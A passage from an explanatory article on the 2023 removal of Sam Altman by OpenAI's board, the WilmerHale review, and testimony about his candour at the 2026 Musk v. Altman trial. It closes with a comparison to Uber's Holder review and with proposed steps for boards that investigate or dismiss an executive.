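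Some of the lawyers involved replied that the review had been careful and free of outside influence, and had "followed the facts wherever they led." Taylor called it "thorough and independent". The employee and the lawyers may both be describing the review honestly, because a review can be thorough about a narrow question. OpenAI asked WilmerHale to examine "the events concerning" the dismissal, and the firm's lawyers could have read 30,000 documents about those events without testing many of Altman's earlier statements. A written report would show which statements they tested.

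The lack of a report has also created a new dispute about candour. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Altman may have been mistaken about meetings he did not attend. If OpenAI had circulated a written report, a list of recipients would settle the matter, but without one, someone would have to ask each director.

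Shivon Zilis, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, testified that her greatest concern was the law firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. She is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial, but some of OpenAI's directors have also told reporters that the doubts might require another investigation.

### Uber's published summary

In 2017 Uber's board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to investigate the company's workplace culture after an engineer publicly described sexual harassment there. Uber published their recommendations in a 13-page document. The first was to reconsider the responsibilities of the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who resigned the same month under pressure from investors.

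Uber did not publish the findings either, so outsiders could not check what Holder's team had learned about any individual. But they could read the changes the investigators recommended and later ask whether Uber had made them. OpenAI's summary was about 800 words and attributed no recommendations to WilmerHale, although OpenAI announced several reforms of its own alongside it. OpenAI also had a stronger reason to publish, because it was a charity whose directors had accused its chief executive of withholding information from them.

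A company can learn from both cases by agreeing the terms of a review before it starts.

1. Have people who do not owe their positions to the executive choose the investigators. If the board has no such members, it could ask a retired judge to choose.
2. List the disputed statements. For each one, the investigators should decide whether it was true and complete, and what the executive knew when he made it.
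3. Give the investigators original messages, including those on personal phones, and let them interview anyone without telling management.
4. Put each allegation and the evidence for it to the executive, and record his answers.
5. Keep the facts apart from the decision. The investigators should report what happened, and the board should decide whether the executive stays.
6. Require a written report that every current and future director may read, with legal advice in a separate document.
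7. Promise in advance to publish at least the number of allegations the investigators examined, and how many they upheld, rejected or could not resolve.

Companies can reasonably object to the sixth term because a written report may help people who sue them, and witnesses may be less frank if they expect their words to be used in court. Investigators can reduce the problem with witnesses by leaving out names where the facts do not depend on them. The legal risk is harder to avoid, but if an AI company leaves its findings unwritten for that reason, later directors have to rely on somebody's memory of a briefing to learn whether the chief executive misled the safety board.

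### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, not whether Altman had misled his directors. Altman's dismissal came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to damage his credibility. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Each side chose what evidence to offer, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided what the jury could hear.

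A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying and has to answer questions from a lawyer who wants to prove her wrong and usually has her old messages and earlier testimony. Zilis said she now remembered messages that she had not recalled in her deposition. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," after Zilis explained that she had reviewed the documents many times since the deposition.

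The former directors finally gave their reasons on the record. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She said she was not surprised to learn on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had concluded from this that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Her inference is plausible, but an executive who did not expect ChatGPT to matter might also have forgotten to mention it.

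McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors were hearing that other people had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. A reporter in the courtroom thought she looked nervous and sometimes spoke haltingly, which is poor evidence of whether she was telling the truth. Toner and McCauley both testified by recorded video rather than live.

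Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had then signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had said much the same in his deposition in October 2025. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he had stopped believing the memo.

Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered "I think so" according to The Mendocino Voice, and "I believe so" according to Bloomberg. Quartz adds that he quickly changed this to an unqualified yes. An honest executive and a dishonest one would probably both have given a similar answer, so it is very weak evidence. The discrepancy between reports of three words spoken in open court is also a reason for caution about people's accounts of private conversations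 from 2019.

More specific questions produced better evidence. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but in court he confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. His Senate statement was accurate about shares he held directly, but incomplete. He has described the indirect stake as insignificant, which may be why he did not mention it.

Altman would not concede that the board had removed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived people, and Altman said he disagreed. According to Reuters' account in The Standard, Molo cited comments from eight witnesses in all, including Musk. These are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati,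 and Toner and McCauley had read Sutskever's memos.

Some witnesses supported Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in all his direct dealings with Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me." Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his business conflicts and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. Their testimony is useful but limited, because an executive can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. Murati's main complaint was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

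The trial also made public a September 2022 memo in which Murati gave Altman feedback, complaining of "constant panic" and of OpenAI trying to do everything fast. She wrote it more than a year before the dismissal, so she did not invent her criticisms of his management to justify the dismissal. However, the passages that Reuters quoted describe chaos and do not support the more serious charge of dishonesty.

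David Schizer, a governance expert hired by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept Altman's conduct over GPT-4 Turbo. Molo had asked him to assume that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The evidence that the model skipped the review is weak, because Murati reportedly made sure that it went through. Schizer's opinion may be sound, but a director should not treat it as evidence of what happened.

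*Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Molo played the jury a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and that this was "its own kind of governance failure". When his own lawyer questioned him, Altman clarified that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. He had also testified that he would return only if the old board left and a new one "would work with me".

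### Musk's credibility and the verdict

Musk was poorly suited to lead an inquiry into Altman's honesty. He founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. OpenAI argued that he was trying to hobble a rival. His stake in the outcome affected which documents his lawyers looked for and showed the jury, though it does not make the documents false.

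OpenAI attacked Musk's honesty in return. Eddy told jurors that he was a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". She argued that he had attached no conditions to his donations and had himself discussed creating a for-profit. Musk grew combative under cross-examination and complained that the questions were "designed to trick me", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had said he would want control of a for-profit only at first, and that he had not believed Musk.

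The judge dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, not because of this evidence. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it, but she adopted it at once. Neither she nor the jury made any finding about whether Altman, Musk or anyone else had been honest.

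The verdict therefore does not vindicate Altman, because the jurors could have believed every accusation against him and still found that Musk had sued too late. Musk also cannot claim that only a technicality prevented a finding that Altman was a liar, because a ruling on the merits would have been about promises to a donor. The court could have made that ruling without deciding what Altman told his directors about GPT-4.

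Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Goldman reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. It is unclear whether Musk appealed. The court's docket would show a notice of appeal, which a party to a federal civil case normally has to file within 30 days of the judgment. A successful appeal could lead to another trial, but that trial would still be about Musk's claims.

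### Comparing the three attempts

| | Dismissal, November 2023 | WilmerHale review, December 2023 to March 2024 | *Musk v. Altman*, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it | Four directors | Taylor and Summers | The judge; each side chose its evidence |
| Evidence | Sutskever's memos, some records and the directors' own experience | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | Sworn testimony, emails, texts, notes and memos |
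| Altman's chance to answer | None before the decision | OpenAI's summary does not mention an interview with him by name | Questioned under oath by both sides |
| Conclusion about his honesty | "Not consistently candid" | None published; a breakdown in trust | None; Musk sued too late |
| What the public received | One sentence of explanation | About 800 words | Testimony and many exhibits |
| Main weakness | No explanation that staff or investors could assess | A narrow mandate and no written report | A rival brought the case, and it was about something else |

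The trial gave the public the most evidence but was the least suited to judging whether Altman had been candid with his board. WilmerHale probably had the best opportunity to answer that question, because it could read the company's records and question people on both sides while their memories were fresh.

### What a board should prepare before it acts

A failed dismissal can weaken a company's oversight, as happened when three of the four directors who removed Altman lost their seats. Suppose a board values a successful dismissal at 10, a reversed one at −8 and doing nothing at 0. It should go ahead only if the chance of success is above about 44%. At 30%, the attempt is worth −2.6 on average. If a few weeks of preparation would raise the chance to 60%, the attempt would then be worth 2.8.

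Preparation takes time, and a plan may leak, as Sutskever feared in 2023. The board should therefore secure the records first and keep the later steps short.

1. Preserve the relevant messages, and have an outside lawyer check the most important allegations with the people who witnessed them.
2. Choose the four or five best-documented incidents. Write one account of them for senior staff and major investors and a shorter one for the public, and have the lawyer clear both.
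3. Ask each source what the board may reveal. If an incident would expose someone who has not agreed, use another.
4. Put the incidents to the executive and give him a day or two to answer. If he might interfere with the evidence, place him on paid leave and suspend his access to the company's systems first.
5. Consider lesser measures. The board could keep him on leave during an investigation, or require written proof of every safety approval he reports.
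6. Appoint an interim chief executive who has read the evidence, agrees with the decision and will defend it to staff. The board's main witness is a bad choice.
7. Find out what investors and partners can do in response. OpenAI's directors needed to know that employees were about to sell shares, and how the buyer would react.
8. Brief senior executives and the largest investors just before the announcement, and answer their questions the same day.
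9. Decide in advance what would justify reversing the decision. If the executive may return, settle beforehand who will investigate him and who will receive the written findings, because the board will have much less bargaining power once staff are threatening to leave.
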